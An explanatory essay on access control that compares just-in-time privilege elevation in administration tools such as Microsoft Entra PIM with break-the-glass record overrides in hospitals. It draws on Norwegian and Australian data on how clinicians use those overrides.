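# Just-in-time elevation and break-the-glass access, and whether AI agents can use the same pattern

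## Restraint, restriction and the arrangements between them

Access control determines which people and programs may read, change or run what a computer system holds. An organisation that wants to protect sensitive material from its own staff can trust them not to misuse broad access, or it can build its systems so that misuse is impossible. Two arrangements fall between these. Just-in-time elevation gives an administrator extra rights on request for a limited period, then withdraws them automatically. Break-the-glass access lets a user, typically a clinician, override a refusal, but the system records the override so that it can be reviewed.

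### A nurse on the night shift

Suppose a nurse works nights on a surgical ward with twenty beds. For most of the shift she needs only those twenty patients' records. But a patient may arrive from another ward without warning, or the emergency department may call about someone who went home last week. She may need any of the perhaps several hundred thousand records the hospital keeps. She should open only a few of them, but nobody can say at the start of the shift which ones she will need.

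She also needs them quickly and often. *Healthcare Worker Contact Networks and the Prevention of Hospital-Acquired Infections*, a study at the University of Iowa Hospitals and Clinics, describes how staff log in to the record system during, just before or just after each patient visit to check test results, vital signs, medication histories and allergies. The hospital had more than 17,000 terminals.

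The hospital can protect its records from this nurse in two basic ways, restraint and restriction. Restraint depends on the person with access choosing not to misuse it. The nurse's professional duty of confidentiality and her fear of losing her job both work this way. Restriction makes an action technically impossible, whatever the person chooses. For example, a record system can block anyone outside the psychiatric unit from viewing a psychiatric file.

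Restriction alone would give a clinician the twenty records on her ward and refuse everything else. If a patient is transferred in at three in the morning, that rule keeps a drug allergy from the person about to give the drug, because somebody had to write the rule beforehand. *Access management via audit?* (Sampemane, 2018), a set of slides by a Google engineer, describes the problem as configuring access at the wrong time and at the wrong granularity. Asking the patient to decide does not solve this either, because, as *Blockchain enabled policy-based access control mechanism to restrict unauthorized access* points out, a comatose patient cannot authorise a doctor to open earlier records.

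Rules written in advance can also allow too much access. *A Framework for Context Sensitive Risk-Based Access Control in Medical Information Systems* criticizes traditional medical systems for relying on predefined permissions without considering the patient's condition or treatment, so staff often get information they do not need. A hospital that fears staff will be refused access they need at three in the morning will tend to write broad rules, and protecting patient information then depends mostly on staff restraint.

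Relying on restraint alone leaves every record open to staff. The nurse can read the file of her neighbour, her former husband or a well-known patient. Most nurses would leave those files alone, but the safeguard has to hold for every employee on every shift, and patients have little means of knowing when it fails. One patient interviewed for *Understanding Patients' Experiences of Digital Ethics in a Digitalised Healthcare System* saw that a healthcare worker other than their dietitian had opened their past reports and could not work out why, though there may have been a good reason. The nurse's restraint also does nothing to stop someone who steals her password, since the thief can open every record she can.

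In the interviews for *Benefits and problems of electronic information exchange*, health care professionals worried that colleagues could browse other patients' information, but accepted that "a 100% secure system is not workable".

### Permission and appropriateness

The nurse's case depends on the difference between permitted access, which the system allows, and appropriate access, which the work justifies. When she opens her neighbour's file out of curiosity, she has permission, but the access is inappropriate. If a patient collapses in front of her and the system refuses her the record, access would be appropriate even though she lacks permission.

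Gunter, Liebovitz and Malin (2011), in *Experience-Based Access Management*, make the same distinction between an "ideal" model of access, which professional and legal standards define, and the access control that a system actually enforces. They propose to narrow the gap through a continuing cycle of adjustment, using access logs and other operational information to build a model of expected access. The need for such a cycle suggests that a hospital is unlikely to get the rules right once and for all.

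Restriction can control only what people are permitted to do. Software can check whether a record belongs to a patient on the ward, but it can't reliably tell whether a nurse is opening it out of curiosity or concern. So when access is permitted but inappropriate, the system has to rely on the user's restraint.

### How systems assign permission

*Health Information System Role-Based Access Control Current Security Trends and Challenges* (De Carvalho Junior and Bandiera-Paiva, 2018) divides access control into three phases. Identification collects a unique name for the user. Authentication checks that the name is theirs, using something they know, have or are. Authorisation then determines which objects the user may reach and what they may do with them. A credential is whatever the user or program presents to pass these checks, such as a password, a smart card or a digital key, and it does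 not reveal what its holder intends to do.

Most hospitals use role-based access control for authorisation. An administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as nurse or pharmacist, and then assigns people to those roles. A role can also include the permissions of other roles. In an example from de Carvalho Junior and Bandiera-Paiva, cardiologists and rheumatologists both have the permissions of specialists, and they and the medical director all have the permissions of doctors and residents. Role-based access control is very convenient because when a nurse moves to another job, an administrator can change her role without changing the underlying permissions.

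A role describes a kind of work, though, and gives little indication of which patient needs that work tonight. De Carvalho Junior and Bandiera-Paiva reviewed 20 articles on role-based access control in health systems and found that 17 argued for adapting it. The main limitations concerned emergency access, delegating rights to another person, and access across organisations. They found no clear indication that role-based access control was obsolete, but they did find that hospitals need to add something to it.

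An arrangement between restraint and restriction should aim for least privilege, the older principle that a person or program should hold only the rights its current job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for protecting information in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued mainly that it limits the damage from an accident or error, which applies even where everyone is honest. They added that it shortens investigations into the misuse of a right, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

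The word "current" makes the principle demanding, because the nurse's job changes from hour to hour even though her role may stay the same for years. Standing access means the rights she holds all the time, whether or not she is using them, and for most of the night she doesn't need most of them. Under strict least privilege, her rights would grow when the transfer arrives and shrink again when the patient leaves.

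### What a log can and cannot hold

Many organisations leave standing access broad and keep an access log, which records who opened or changed what, and when. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* lists the elements of a log entry in a health record system as the viewer, the action, the time and the patient record. An investigator can use these to find every record that one employee opened, or every employee who opened one record. *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* lists both searches as standard uses of such a log, along with searches for failed logins.

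That list doesn't include the purpose of the access. An entry for the nurse opening her neighbour's file looks the same as one for a file she needed. To tell them apart, someone needs other information, such as the staff rota, the patient's treatment or a reason the nurse gave at the time.

A trust-plus-audit regime combines broad standing access with logging and penalties, and puts no barrier at the moment of access. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the underlying idea as "compromise recording". Their example was a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the next legitimate user will discover the loss. They doubted that the idea carried over well to computers, where an intrusion usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the traces. Modern systems can protect their logs much better, but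 the nurse's case presents a different difficulty. Her misuse damages nothing and leaves an ordinary log entry, so the hospital learns of it only if someone asks about that entry.

### Seven steps

A system can require people to follow a procedure before gaining access, which is a middle option between allowing access freely and denying it. Saltzer and Schroeder called such a rule a "prescript" and noted that it creates an opportunity for human judgment about the need. In their everyday example, a manager may open an employee's locked cabinet, but in some organisations only after collecting the key from a security office, which records this in a logbook. For computers, they suggested that a change to access rights might trigger an entry in an audit trail, a day's delay, or a wait until a second person attempts the same change.

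Just-in-time elevation and break-the-glass access both build on this idea, and seven steps are enough to describe them.

1. Request. The user asks for access that they do not yet have. This step restricts, because the record or server stays closed until someone asks.
2. Stated reason. The user says why. This relies on restraint. Software can insist on an answer, and can sometimes compare it with a rota or a repair ticket, but a user who is willing to lie can usually write something plausible.
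3. Decision. A person or an automatic rule accepts or refuses the request. The step restricts only if whoever decides is independent of the user and really can refuse. If the user's own confirmation is enough, the decision rests on restraint.
4. Grant. Acceptance produces a grant, a decision that gives a named holder specified rights, usually with an expiry time. The grant restricts by its scope, since everything outside it stays closed. Inside it, the holder is on trust.
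5. Expiry. The rights end without anyone having to remember to remove them. This restricts by time. The timing takes some care: Saltzer and Schroeder observed that withdrawing access from someone in the middle of using it can severely disrupt them, while letting them finish may expose the very material that the owner wants to protect.
6. Log. The system records the request, the reason and the use. A log blocks nothing. It supports restraint, and it needs a restriction of its own, which is that the holder cannot alter it.
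7. Review with consequences. After-the-fact review means checking logged accesses once they have happened, to decide whether each was justified. It acts on restraint, through what people expect to happen to them. A reviewer can take away rights for the future, but cannot make someone forget what they have read.

For example, an administrator who needs to repair a payroll server at night asks for rights on that one server and cites the fault report. The manager on call approves the rights for two hours, after which they lapse. During those two hours, only her own restraint keeps her from reading her colleagues' salaries. She could not read them the next morning, or from a different server, because she would not have the rights.

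Break-the-glass access looks similar, but the nurse makes the decision alone. When the system refuses her the record of a patient from another ward, she confirms that she wants to override the refusal, gives a reason, and the record opens at once. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual conditions as mandatory justification, automatic logging and later review. The steps that protect the patient are the log and the review, because the nurse could open her neighbour's file just as quickly by typing the same reason.

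The number of steps in an arrangement is a poor measure of how well it works. Approval is a formality if the manager approves every request, and a log that nobody reads deters people only if they believe someone reads it.

### The arrangements compared

The table compares the two hybrids with the simpler arrangements. The entries describe typical designs, and actual systems vary, particularly in how long an override lasts.

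| Arrangement | Before access | During use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing access with audit | The user logs in; nobody asks for a reason | The limits of the user's role, and restraint within them | The log holds the access; a reviewer may check it and penalties may follow |
| Just-in-time elevation | The user requests specified rights and gives a reason; a person or rule accepts or refuses | The scope and expiry of the grant, and restraint within them | The rights lapse automatically; a reviewer can compare the use with the request |
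| Break-the-glass access | The system refuses; the user overrides the refusal and gives a reason | The scope of the override and any time limit, but mainly restraint | The log marks the override, and a reviewer should check whether it was justified |
| Outright denial | The system refuses and offers no override | No use takes place | The log may hold the attempt; a legitimate need goes unmet or the user finds another route |

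The arrangements differ most in when someone other than the user judges whether a particular access is justified. This happens before access with just-in-time elevation and afterwards with break-the-glass access. Under standing access with audit, it may never happen. Outright denial doesn't allow for it, because whoever wrote the rule refused access in advance without knowing the case.

Whether to check a request before or after granting access depends largely on how much harm a delay would do and whether anyone can repair the harm from misuse. A ten-minute delay is tolerable for most server repairs but can kill a bleeding patient, which is a strong reason for hospitals to check afterwards. The drawback is that checking afterwards exposes patients to privacy breaches, which are hard to repair. An organisation can often restore a server from a backup, but it can't make a diagnosis secret again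 once the patient's neighbours know it.

A single system can use all of these arrangements at once. Our nurse might have standing access to the records on her ward and break-the-glass access to other patients' records, but no way to delete entries from the log. The block on deletion is part of a ceiling, a limit on rights that no request, reason or approval in the ordinary process can exceed. Saltzer and Schroeder described a simple version, in which a department manager lets employees share their files as they like, but nobody outside the department can ever get access. An organisation can be fairly relaxed about requests beneath the ceiling, because even a dishonest reason and a careless approval cannot grant rights above it.

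Credential holders can also be AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools and credentials. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Simon Willison's definition, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

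## How time-bound elevation works for administrators

Software companies developed just-in-time elevation for the people who run computer systems. An administrator may be able to create accounts, reset other people's passwords and delete data in bulk, and anyone who takes over the account can do the same. *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector* (Waltermire, Conroy et al., 2018) calls these privileged accounts the "keys to the kingdom" and lists theft, espionage, sabotage and ransom among the results of misuse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the guide as a draft and stopped work on it in 2022, but NIST's general catalogue of security controls covers most of the same material.

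The main example here is Microsoft Entra ID, which organisations use to manage accounts and roles across Microsoft's cloud services. Its elevation feature is Privileged Identity Management (PIM).

### A role held in reserve

Suppose an administrator repairs her company's email system a few times a month. Microsoft explains that in the past, the company would have given her a permanently active administrator role. With PIM, the company can make her eligible for the role instead. The role then appears in her list but gives her no rights until she activates it. Microsoft notes that she then has the same access as a permanent administrator, and that the only difference is that she doesn't need it all the time.

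An administrator can't make herself eligible for a role. A colleague who is a Privileged Role Administrator or Global Administrator has to do that. The colleague chooses the role, the resources it covers and the dates between which she may activate it, or makes her eligible permanently. She can then activate only what her eligibility covers.

The choice of role matters as much as the time limit. In Microsoft's example, someone who occasionally manages Microsoft 365 features becomes eligible for the Exchange Online Administrator role, which covers email, rather than the much broader Global Administrator role.

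### From request to activation

Suppose email stops reaching the sales department. The administrator opens her list of roles, selects the email role and asks to activate it. She can limit the role to particular resources, set a later start time and choose how long it lasts. Her company sets the maximum duration, and Microsoft allows anything from one to 24 hours.

PIM can then prompt her to prove her identity again with multifactor authentication, which requires a second form of proof, such as a code on her phone, in addition to her password. However, it may skip the prompt if she has provided this proof earlier in the session, so an intruder who has taken over the session could avoid it too. The company can close most of this gap with a separate access rule that requires a new sign-in at every activation. Even then, one new sign-in covers any other eligible roles she activates in the next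 ten minutes.

Next, the administrator gives a reason for her request. The company can require a written justification and a support ticket number, but Microsoft describes the ticket number as "an information-only field", and PIM doesn't check it against any ticketing system. She could enter the number of a ticket that was closed last year. A reviewer could discover this later by looking up the ticket, but at the time of the request the company relies on her not to do it.

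If the company doesn't require approval, PIM activates the role as soon as she passes the checks and fills in the form. If it does, PIM emails the approvers and holds the request until one of them answers. Approvers don't need an administrator role themselves, so a company could choose someone who understands the work but lacks the permissions to do it.

Microsoft recommends naming at least two approvers, which helps when one is away. According to *Lab 26*, a Microsoft training exercise, the first approver to respond settles the request, and a company cannot require two approvals. NIST's catalogue includes a stricter control, dual authorization, under which a privileged command runs only after two authorised people approve it. NIST suggests rotating approval duty among different people to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to consider the risk of delay where safety depends on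 an immediate response.

Requiring approval for activation can also lock a company out of its own system. This happens if all the senior administrators are eligible but none is active, and nobody has named an approver. To avoid this, Microsoft advises companies to name specific approvers and set up emergency access accounts.

Once PIM accepts the request, it adds an active assignment to the administrator's account within seconds.

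### Use, expiry and revocation

She can now repair the email system. Microsoft's overview of PIM lists notifications of activations and a downloadable audit history, but not recordings of what the administrator does in her session. Some other products do record sessions. LastPass, a password management vendor, lists recording and auditing privileged sessions as a function of products in this field.

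These records show a reviewer different things. The activation record shows that she was able to change the email system between ten and twelve o'clock. A log of privileged functions, which NIST's catalogue calls for, would show that she changed a particular setting at 10.40. A session recording might also show which messages she opened.

The activated role belongs to the administrator's account, so she can use it from another browser session, device or location. If a company requires her to activate the role from an approved laptop, she could still use it from an unapproved one. Microsoft's remedy is a second access rule that applies to anyone signing in with the role active.

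When the time runs out, PIM removes the active assignment. She can also give up the role early, though not in the first five minutes. The removal takes seconds, but an application may have stored the fact that she has the role. The email system, for example, may still accept her commands after PIM shows that the role has ended. The time between when a right is withdrawn and when it stops working is called revocation delay, and it depends on how each application works.

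Systems other than Microsoft's can have this problem too. In an example from NIST, an administrator removes a user from a group, but she keeps her access to a file until the next time someone opens it. If access must be revoked immediately and the system can't do that, NIST expects the organisation to find another way. It could end the user's sessions, which forces every application to check her rights again when she returns.

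The administrator remains eligible after the role expires, so she can repeat the procedure the next time email fails. If her eligibility has an end date, she can ask to extend or renew it, and a Global Administrator or Privileged Role Administrator must approve the request. NIST also calls for organisations to check periodically whether people still need their privileges and remove any they don't.

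### Other ways to elevate

PIM elevates a person for a period, while the sudo command on Unix and Linux systems elevates one command at a time. A configuration file lists which users may run which commands with the rights of another account, usually "root", which can do anything on the machine. The user types sudo before the command and enters her own password, and the extra rights last until the command finishes. She normally doesn't have to enter the password again for further commands in the next few minutes.

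Sudo doesn't require a reason or another person's approval, so its protection depends almost entirely on how narrow the rules are. A rule that lets an administrator restart the mail server gives her very little else, but one that lets her run any command also lets her open a root session and leave it running all day.

A password vault instead stores the passwords of powerful shared accounts. An administrator checks one out, uses it and returns it, and a well-configured vault then changes the password so that her copy no longer works. NIST points out that when people share an account, nobody can be sure who did what. The vault's log helps by showing who had the password at the time. But while the administrator knows the password only temporarily, the account always keeps its full rights, so an intruder who gets into it another way can use all of them.

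A third approach is to create a new account for each request and delete it afterwards. Vendors often describe this as "zero standing privileges", meaning that nobody holds administrative rights when there is no administrative work to do. An attacker then has no dormant administrator account to find. Two controls in NIST's catalogue support parts of this design. One requires the system to remove or disable temporary accounts automatically after a set period, rather than relying on an administrator to do it. The other requires the organisation to set rules in advance for accounts that a system creates as it runs.

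The name overstates the result somewhat, because the service that creates these accounts must be able to grant powerful rights at any hour and so has a great deal of standing access itself. The design moves that access from many people to one piece of software. This is probably an improvement if the organisation can protect the software well, but anyone who takes control of it can create whatever accounts they like.

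| Method | What remains between jobs | Who or what decides | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role activation in PIM | An eligible role with no live rights | Automatic checks, with or without a human approver | PIM removes the role, though applications may lag |
| sudo | A rule in a configuration file | The rule, usually after a password check | The command finishes |
| Checked-out password | A shared account with full rights | The vault's rules, sometimes with an approver | The vault changes the password |
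| Temporary account | A service that can create accounts | The service's rules, sometimes with an approver | The service deletes the account |

### Measuring exposure

A simple measure helps to compare these arrangements. Exposure is the sum of each right's weight multiplied by the time for which someone holds it:

E = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ

Here w is a weight for the harm that misuse of the right could do, and t is the number of hours per week that the right is active. The weights depend on judgment, so the result is useful for comparing two arrangements in the same organisation but has little meaning alone.

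Suppose the email role has a weight of 10 and the administrator uses it for two hours a week. With standing access, the role is live for all 168 hours of the week, so the exposure is 10 × 168, or 1,680. If she activates it only for the two hours she needs, the exposure is 10 × 2, or 20, a reduction of 1 − 2/168, or about 99%.

To get the full 99%, the role has to be live only while she is working. Suppose her two hours consist of four half-hour jobs on different days, and she accepts an eight-hour activation each time. The role is then live for 32 hours, and the reduction falls to 81%. This seems to be a common problem. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026), which describes weaknesses the consultancy often finds at clients, reports that many organisations allow activations of more than four hours. Users can choose a shorter time, but they often leave the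 setting unchanged. Compass Security gives no counts, so its findings show that these weaknesses occur in practice but not how widespread they are.

Roles that the company leaves out matter even more. Compass Security also finds organisations that use PIM for well-known roles, such as Global Administrator, but leave other highly privileged roles permanently active. If an administrator has two roles of weight 10 and the company moves one of them to a two-hour activation, her total exposure drops by only 49%, from 3,360 to 1,700.

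Under this formula, a company can also reduce exposure without shortening the time an administrator holds a role. Replacing a role of weight 10 with a narrower one of weight 2 cuts exposure by 80%, even if the administrator holds it all week. Narrowing the role and shortening the time together reduces exposure further, to 2 × 2 = 4.

Revocation delay also lengthens exposure. If the email system continues to accept the administrator's commands for an hour after the role expires, a two-hour activation gives three hours of access. Exposure is then 50% higher than the company thinks, although still 98% lower than with standing access.

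### What the reduction buys

Time-bound elevation most clearly helps when an administrator's credentials are stolen while her role is inactive. Suppose a thief gets her password at a random moment, tries it at once and has no way to activate the role. If the role is live for two hours a week, the chance that it is live at that moment is 2 in 168, or about 1.2%, compared with 100% under standing access. Time-bound elevation also prevents some accidents, since the administrator cannot damage the email system by mistake while reading her own messages if the role is inactive.

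But cutting exposure by 99% cuts risk by less than that, because an intruder can wait for the administrator to activate her role. If the thief keeps access to her account for a day, and her single two-hour session could fall at any time in the week, the chance that the two overlap is 26 in 168, or about 15%. If he keeps access for a week, he is certain to be there when she activates the role. Compass Security warns that a stolen sign-in session can remain usable for up to 90 days if the company hasn't limited it, and in that time she would activate a weekly role about a dozen times. PIM checks the user when she activates the role but doesn't close sessions that are already open, so the company needs to limit the length of sign-in sessions as well as roles.

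Some intruders can activate the role themselves without waiting. If PIM accepts proof of identity from earlier in the session and no human has to approve, an eligible role is almost as useful to them as an active one. They have to type a reason, but any plausible one will do. For the most powerful roles, Compass Security therefore recommends requiring a fresh sign-in and human approval for every activation, and limiting each activation to a maximum of two to four hours. It adds that the sign-in checks have a short tolerance period, so restrictions on the device or location are useful too.

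Elevation protects even less against an administrator who intends to misuse her rights. As with the payroll server, while the role is active, only her own restraint keeps her from reading messages she has no need to see. The time limit restricts how long she has, but copying a mailbox may take only minutes.

The effects of a short activation can also far outlast it. The Privileged Role Administrator role is an obvious danger because its holder can manage assignments to every other role. If the company allows permanent active assignments, someone with this role for ten minutes can give another account administrator rights that never expire. Two measures can limit these lasting effects. A configuration check from the security software company Tenable, *5.3.5 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Privileged Role Administrator activation*, recommends human approval for this role in particular.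 Compass Security recommends forbidding permanent active assignments for all but emergency accounts.

Human approval becomes less reliable as people get used to saying yes. If 50 administrators each activated a role twice a day, they would produce 500 requests in a five-day week. An approver who knows nearly all of them are legitimate has little reason to study each one. PIM also lets approvers accept or reject requests in bulk, which saves time but makes it easier to approve a bad request along with the good ones.

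Compass Security suggests letting service desk staff activate the roles they use every day for 10 to 12 hours without approval. It argues that approval and notifications add little security for these roles and tire the people who receive them. It keeps human approval for rarely used and sensitive roles. This seems sensible, but longer activations make the time limit less effective at reducing exposure in routine work. Someone who activates a role for 10 hours on five days a week has it for 50 of the week's 168 hours, which is about 70% less exposure than with permanent access.

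Repeated renewal can remove the benefit of time-bound elevation altogether. If a company sets the maximum at 24 hours and an administrator activates the role again every morning, she effectively has standing access. Each request may look reasonable, so an approver who sees them one at a time could easily miss the pattern, but a reviewer who adds up the hours would find it quickly. If someone needs a role every day, the company should look for a narrower one that she can safely hold for longer.

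### How many rights go unused

Elevation is most attractive when people hold many rights they rarely use. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* claims that this is normal. Drawing on more than 500 risk assessments across the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it reports that identities (accounts belonging to people or programs) used only 1% of their permissions. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, and more than half were "super admins" with access to all permissions and resources.

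These figures come from a vendor, and the report ends by inviting readers to try the Microsoft product that finds unused permissions. The organisations may also be unusual, since a company that agrees to a risk assessment may already suspect it has a problem.

The 1% figure is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the report counts more than 40,000 different permissions across the platforms. An administrator who held them all would have to use at least 400 different ones to reach 1%. Some permissions are important even though people rarely use them, such as the right to restore a system from backup. An unused permission may therefore still be necessary, but it is a good candidate for elevation because its holder would seldom have to request it.

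Later and competing figures are higher but still small. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* covers 209 million identities among the same product's customers and puts the share of permissions used at 2%. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* reports 5.3% across all users and roles for 2022, based on data from Permiso, another cloud security company. The share depends on who is counting and how, and all three figures come from companies that sell cloud security, but even the highest would leave almost 95% of permissions unused.

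In Microsoft's 2023 report, programs such as scripts, applications and virtual machines outnumber human users ten to one. More than 80% of these programs are inactive, and they use less than 5% of their permissions. Much of our administrator's procedure doesn't suit them, since an ordinary script can't answer a phone prompt or explain to an approver why it needs a role. A company that introduces elevation only for its staff could therefore leave most of its unused permissions in place.

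Counts of unused permissions show how much exposure elevation could remove, but not whether it prevents incidents. Testing that would require comparing similar organisations with and without elevation, or the same organisations before and after they introduce it. Even those results would be hard to interpret, because companies that introduce elevation often improve other protections at the same time. Compass Security has also seen organisations do the opposite and leave out other important protections because they assumed PIM already kept their administrators safe.

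## How break-the-glass access works in hospitals, and how it is used

Hospitals use break-the-glass access where a patient could die while staff wait for an approver. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass. Anyone can reach the alarm quickly, but they have to break the pane, and others will notice. Break-the-glass access protects patients only if staff use it rarely and someone checks each time they do. In Norway, hospital staff used it constantly, and in Australia, many clinics and pharmacies did not know that their own staff had used it.

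### From refusal to review

Suppose the emergency department sends a patient to our nurse's surgical ward before anyone has recorded the transfer. She searches for his name, and the system blocks access to his record because it finds no link between them.

Systems check for this link in different ways. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to hospital records, describes the checks in DIPS, a record system from the country's largest supplier. DIPS opens a record automatically if, for example, the patient is on the user's ward, has an appointment there or appears on the operating list. According to ANAO, Australia's national audit office, patients there can restrict access themselves by putting an access code on their national record, My Health Record, or on single documents in it, so that only the providers they choose can read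 them.

The nurse then typically sees a warning that the record lies outside her normal access, that she may override the refusal, and that the system will record it if she does. She can still stop here, and probably will if she clicked on the wrong name.

A user who goes on must give a reason. DIPS has two routes, called green light and blue light. Green light covers legitimate needs that the automatic checks missed, and the user picks a reason from a list. The standard list includes an enquiry from the patient, follow-up work, teaching, research and computer maintenance. Blue light is for emergencies, and the user must write the reason in her own words.

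The record then opens at once, without anyone's approval. A blue-light override generally opens all of the patient's medical data, although each hospital can withhold some types of document, such as psychiatric notes. Australia's override has firmer limits. OAIC's *Handling of personal information* (2024), a survey by the country's privacy regulator, explains that it opens documents the patient has restricted, but not deleted information, hidden documents or the patient's personal notes.

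Hystad lists some common precautions for emergency overrides. The user may have to retype her password, which stops a passer-by from using her unlocked screen. The access may expire after a set time. The override may also open only part of the record, so she has to repeat it to see each further part.

An override may trigger an alert. My Health Record, for example, automatically notifies its operator of every override, and patients can choose to receive a text message or email as well.

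Finally, someone has to decide whether the override was justified. Norway's information security code for the health sector tells hospitals to follow up each emergency override as a deviation from normal procedure. In our nurse's case, a reviewer could compare the time of the override with the patient's movements. If she broke the glass at 3.05 and the hospital recorded his arrival on her ward at 3.10, the reviewer can settle the case in a minute. If he never came near the ward, the reviewer has to ask her why she used the override.

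### What American law requires

In the United States, the main rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its regulation on technical safeguards, 45 CFR 164.312, requires hospitals to restrict electronic health information to people and programs with access rights. As part of this, hospitals must have procedures for "obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency".

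The same regulation requires audit controls, mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in the systems that hold the information. A hospital that keeps a log but never reads it meets only half of this requirement. A companion regulation, 45 CFR 164.308, also requires hospitals to review audit logs and similar records regularly.

Neither regulation mentions a warning screen, a stated reason or an override button, and both leave the method to the hospital. The word "emergency" also covers events such as a disaster that cuts off the electricity, an example given in guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services. A hospital therefore needs a way to reach records when its systems are down, as well as when access controls block a clinician. Break-the-glass access is one way to handle the second problem.

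### Three answers instead of two

An ordinary access rule either permits or denies access. Break-the-glass access adds a third outcome, in which the user overrides the rule and gets access with obligations attached. An obligation is something the user or the system must do in return, such as giving a reason or alerting a security manager.

Let N be the set of user and record pairs that the hospital's normal rules allow. Let G be the further pairs that the hospital will open to someone who breaks the glass. For a user u and a record r, the decision is:

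- permit, if (u, r) is in N;
- permit after override, with obligations, if (u, r) is in G but not in N;
- deny, if (u, r) is in neither set.

The last line sets a limit that no reason the user gives can take her past. If a hospital makes N too small, clinicians have to override constantly to do their jobs. If it makes G too large, a dishonest user can reach almost any record by typing a sentence.

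*The G-ACM Tool* (2016) describes a rule-based program for managing access that lets patients choose whether clinicians can override a restriction on part of their record. A patient can "seal" that part, which hides it by default. A clinician can break the seal, but the program logs this and notifies security managers. If the patient asks to "seal and lock" it instead, nobody can open it under any circumstances. The rule for breaking a seal takes some care to write, because it must open the record only for the person who broke the seal, not for everyone with the same role.

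The idea developed over about a decade. Dean Povey's *Optimistic Security* (1999) proposed that a system should allow unusual requests, assuming most are legitimate, and that administrators should later find the unreasonable ones and reverse their effects. This works for an altered dosage but not for a breach of privacy, which cannot be reversed.

In 2009 Ana Ferreira and colleagues added break-the-glass access to role-based access control, in a model called BTG-RBAC. An administrator can give a role permission to break the glass, just as they can give it permission to read. A doctor who has this permission but lacks normal access can then choose to override the restriction, while a user with neither is refused. The group described how a Portuguese health institution was introducing the model for genetic information, which by law only a small group of professionals could access. In her doctoral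 thesis, *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems* (2010), Ferreira argues that the model allows staff to handle unforeseen situations "in a controlled manner".

*Extending Access Control Models with Break-Glass* (Achim Brucker and Helmut Petritsch, 2009) splits the third answer into levels of emergency, each permitting more than the one below. A hospital could use these levels to let any clinician see allergies and current medicines after a simple override, but open the whole file only at a higher level, where the override also pages a supervisor.

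These models make exceptions more orderly, but someone still has to decide what goes into G. Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues accept that hospitals need break-the-glass access in emergencies, yet call it "a serious system weakness". They propose separate sets of rules, called "policy spaces", so that a hospital can manage exceptions instead of letting staff bypass its rules altogether.

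*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a way to limit what is disclosed in each emergency when the patient cannot consent. The system infers the patient's emergency conditions and limits disclosure to match. It ties each override to the clinician, the patient's biometric identity, the inferred conditions, the permitted scope and the time. It also stores a cryptographic digest of the patient's biometric and physiological readings, which a reviewer could use to check that nobody altered the readings later.

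Under such a rule, a clinician treating a patient with signs of a heart attack might be able to open the patient's cardiac history but not a record of fertility treatment. This would protect privacy much better than opening everything. But if the software misclassifies the emergency, the clinician is denied access again, which is what break-the-glass access is meant to prevent.

### Emergency accounts for administrators

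IT departments also use the term "break glass", but for a different problem, in which no administrator can sign in to repair a system. This can happen when all of a company's administrators confirm their identity through a phone service and the service fails, or when one of them writes a faulty access rule that blocks everyone.

An emergency access account is a way around this. Microsoft recommends that companies using Entra ID keep at least two, each with a permanently active administrator role. The accounts should not belong to any one person or depend on the same sign-in methods as ordinary administrator accounts. A company can lock the credentials in a safe and set an alert for any sign-in.

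The nurse uses her override while the login system is working, whereas the administrator uses the emergency account because that system has failed. The system has identified the nurse and denied her access to one record, which she then opens under her own name. The emergency account gives the administrator full control of everything. Because the account is shared, the company also needs a record of who opened the safe.

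An emergency account is also standing access, which just-in-time elevation is supposed to remove. A company accepts it because the alternative is a permanent lockout. But a well-run company should need the account very rarely, apart from tests, so it can investigate every use. Hospitals cannot expect clinical overrides to be so rare, and in Norway they were very common.

### Norway's everyday exceptions

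In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system. The system had two kinds of override, one for emergencies and one, called actualization, for ordinary work that the rules had not foreseen. Actualization was similar to the green light in DIPS. The study concluded that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to be exceptions.

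Hystad gives counts for eight hospitals in central Norway from Røstad's later doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009). In one month, staff used the routine override for 17% of record openings. That was 54,096 times, or more than once a minute on average. They used the emergency override only 67 times, about once for every 800 routine overrides. Hystad prints the emergency share as 0.07% of record openings, but the counts above give about 0.02%, so the 17% and 0.07% may be shares of different totals.

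Other Norwegian hospitals had similar figures. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, a 2008 project found that routine overrides accounted for about 15% of the documents that staff opened.

Most of these overrides were probably legitimate. According to Røstad's thesis, care is often unpredictable and hard to fit into strict rules. Doctors may revise a diagnosis several times before they find the real problem, and the patient moves between departments as the diagnosis changes. If access rules follow the organisation chart, each move can leave the new staff without access, so they use the override.

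But nobody could confirm this from the log. Røstad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to check for misuse because the log was so large and the reasons contained so little information. At two minutes per override, reviewing one month's overrides from the eight hospitals would take about 1,800 hours, which is full-time work for more than eleven people.

The stated reasons did little to shorten the task. According to a reader's notes on the 2006 paper, posted on a University of Waterloo web page, users wrote only 8% of the reasons themselves and picked the rest from a list. In the Oslo project, a third of the most frequent users did not choose a reason deliberately. The project also interviewed 17 staff members who often used the override. About half found the procedure irritating, and about half said you get used to it.

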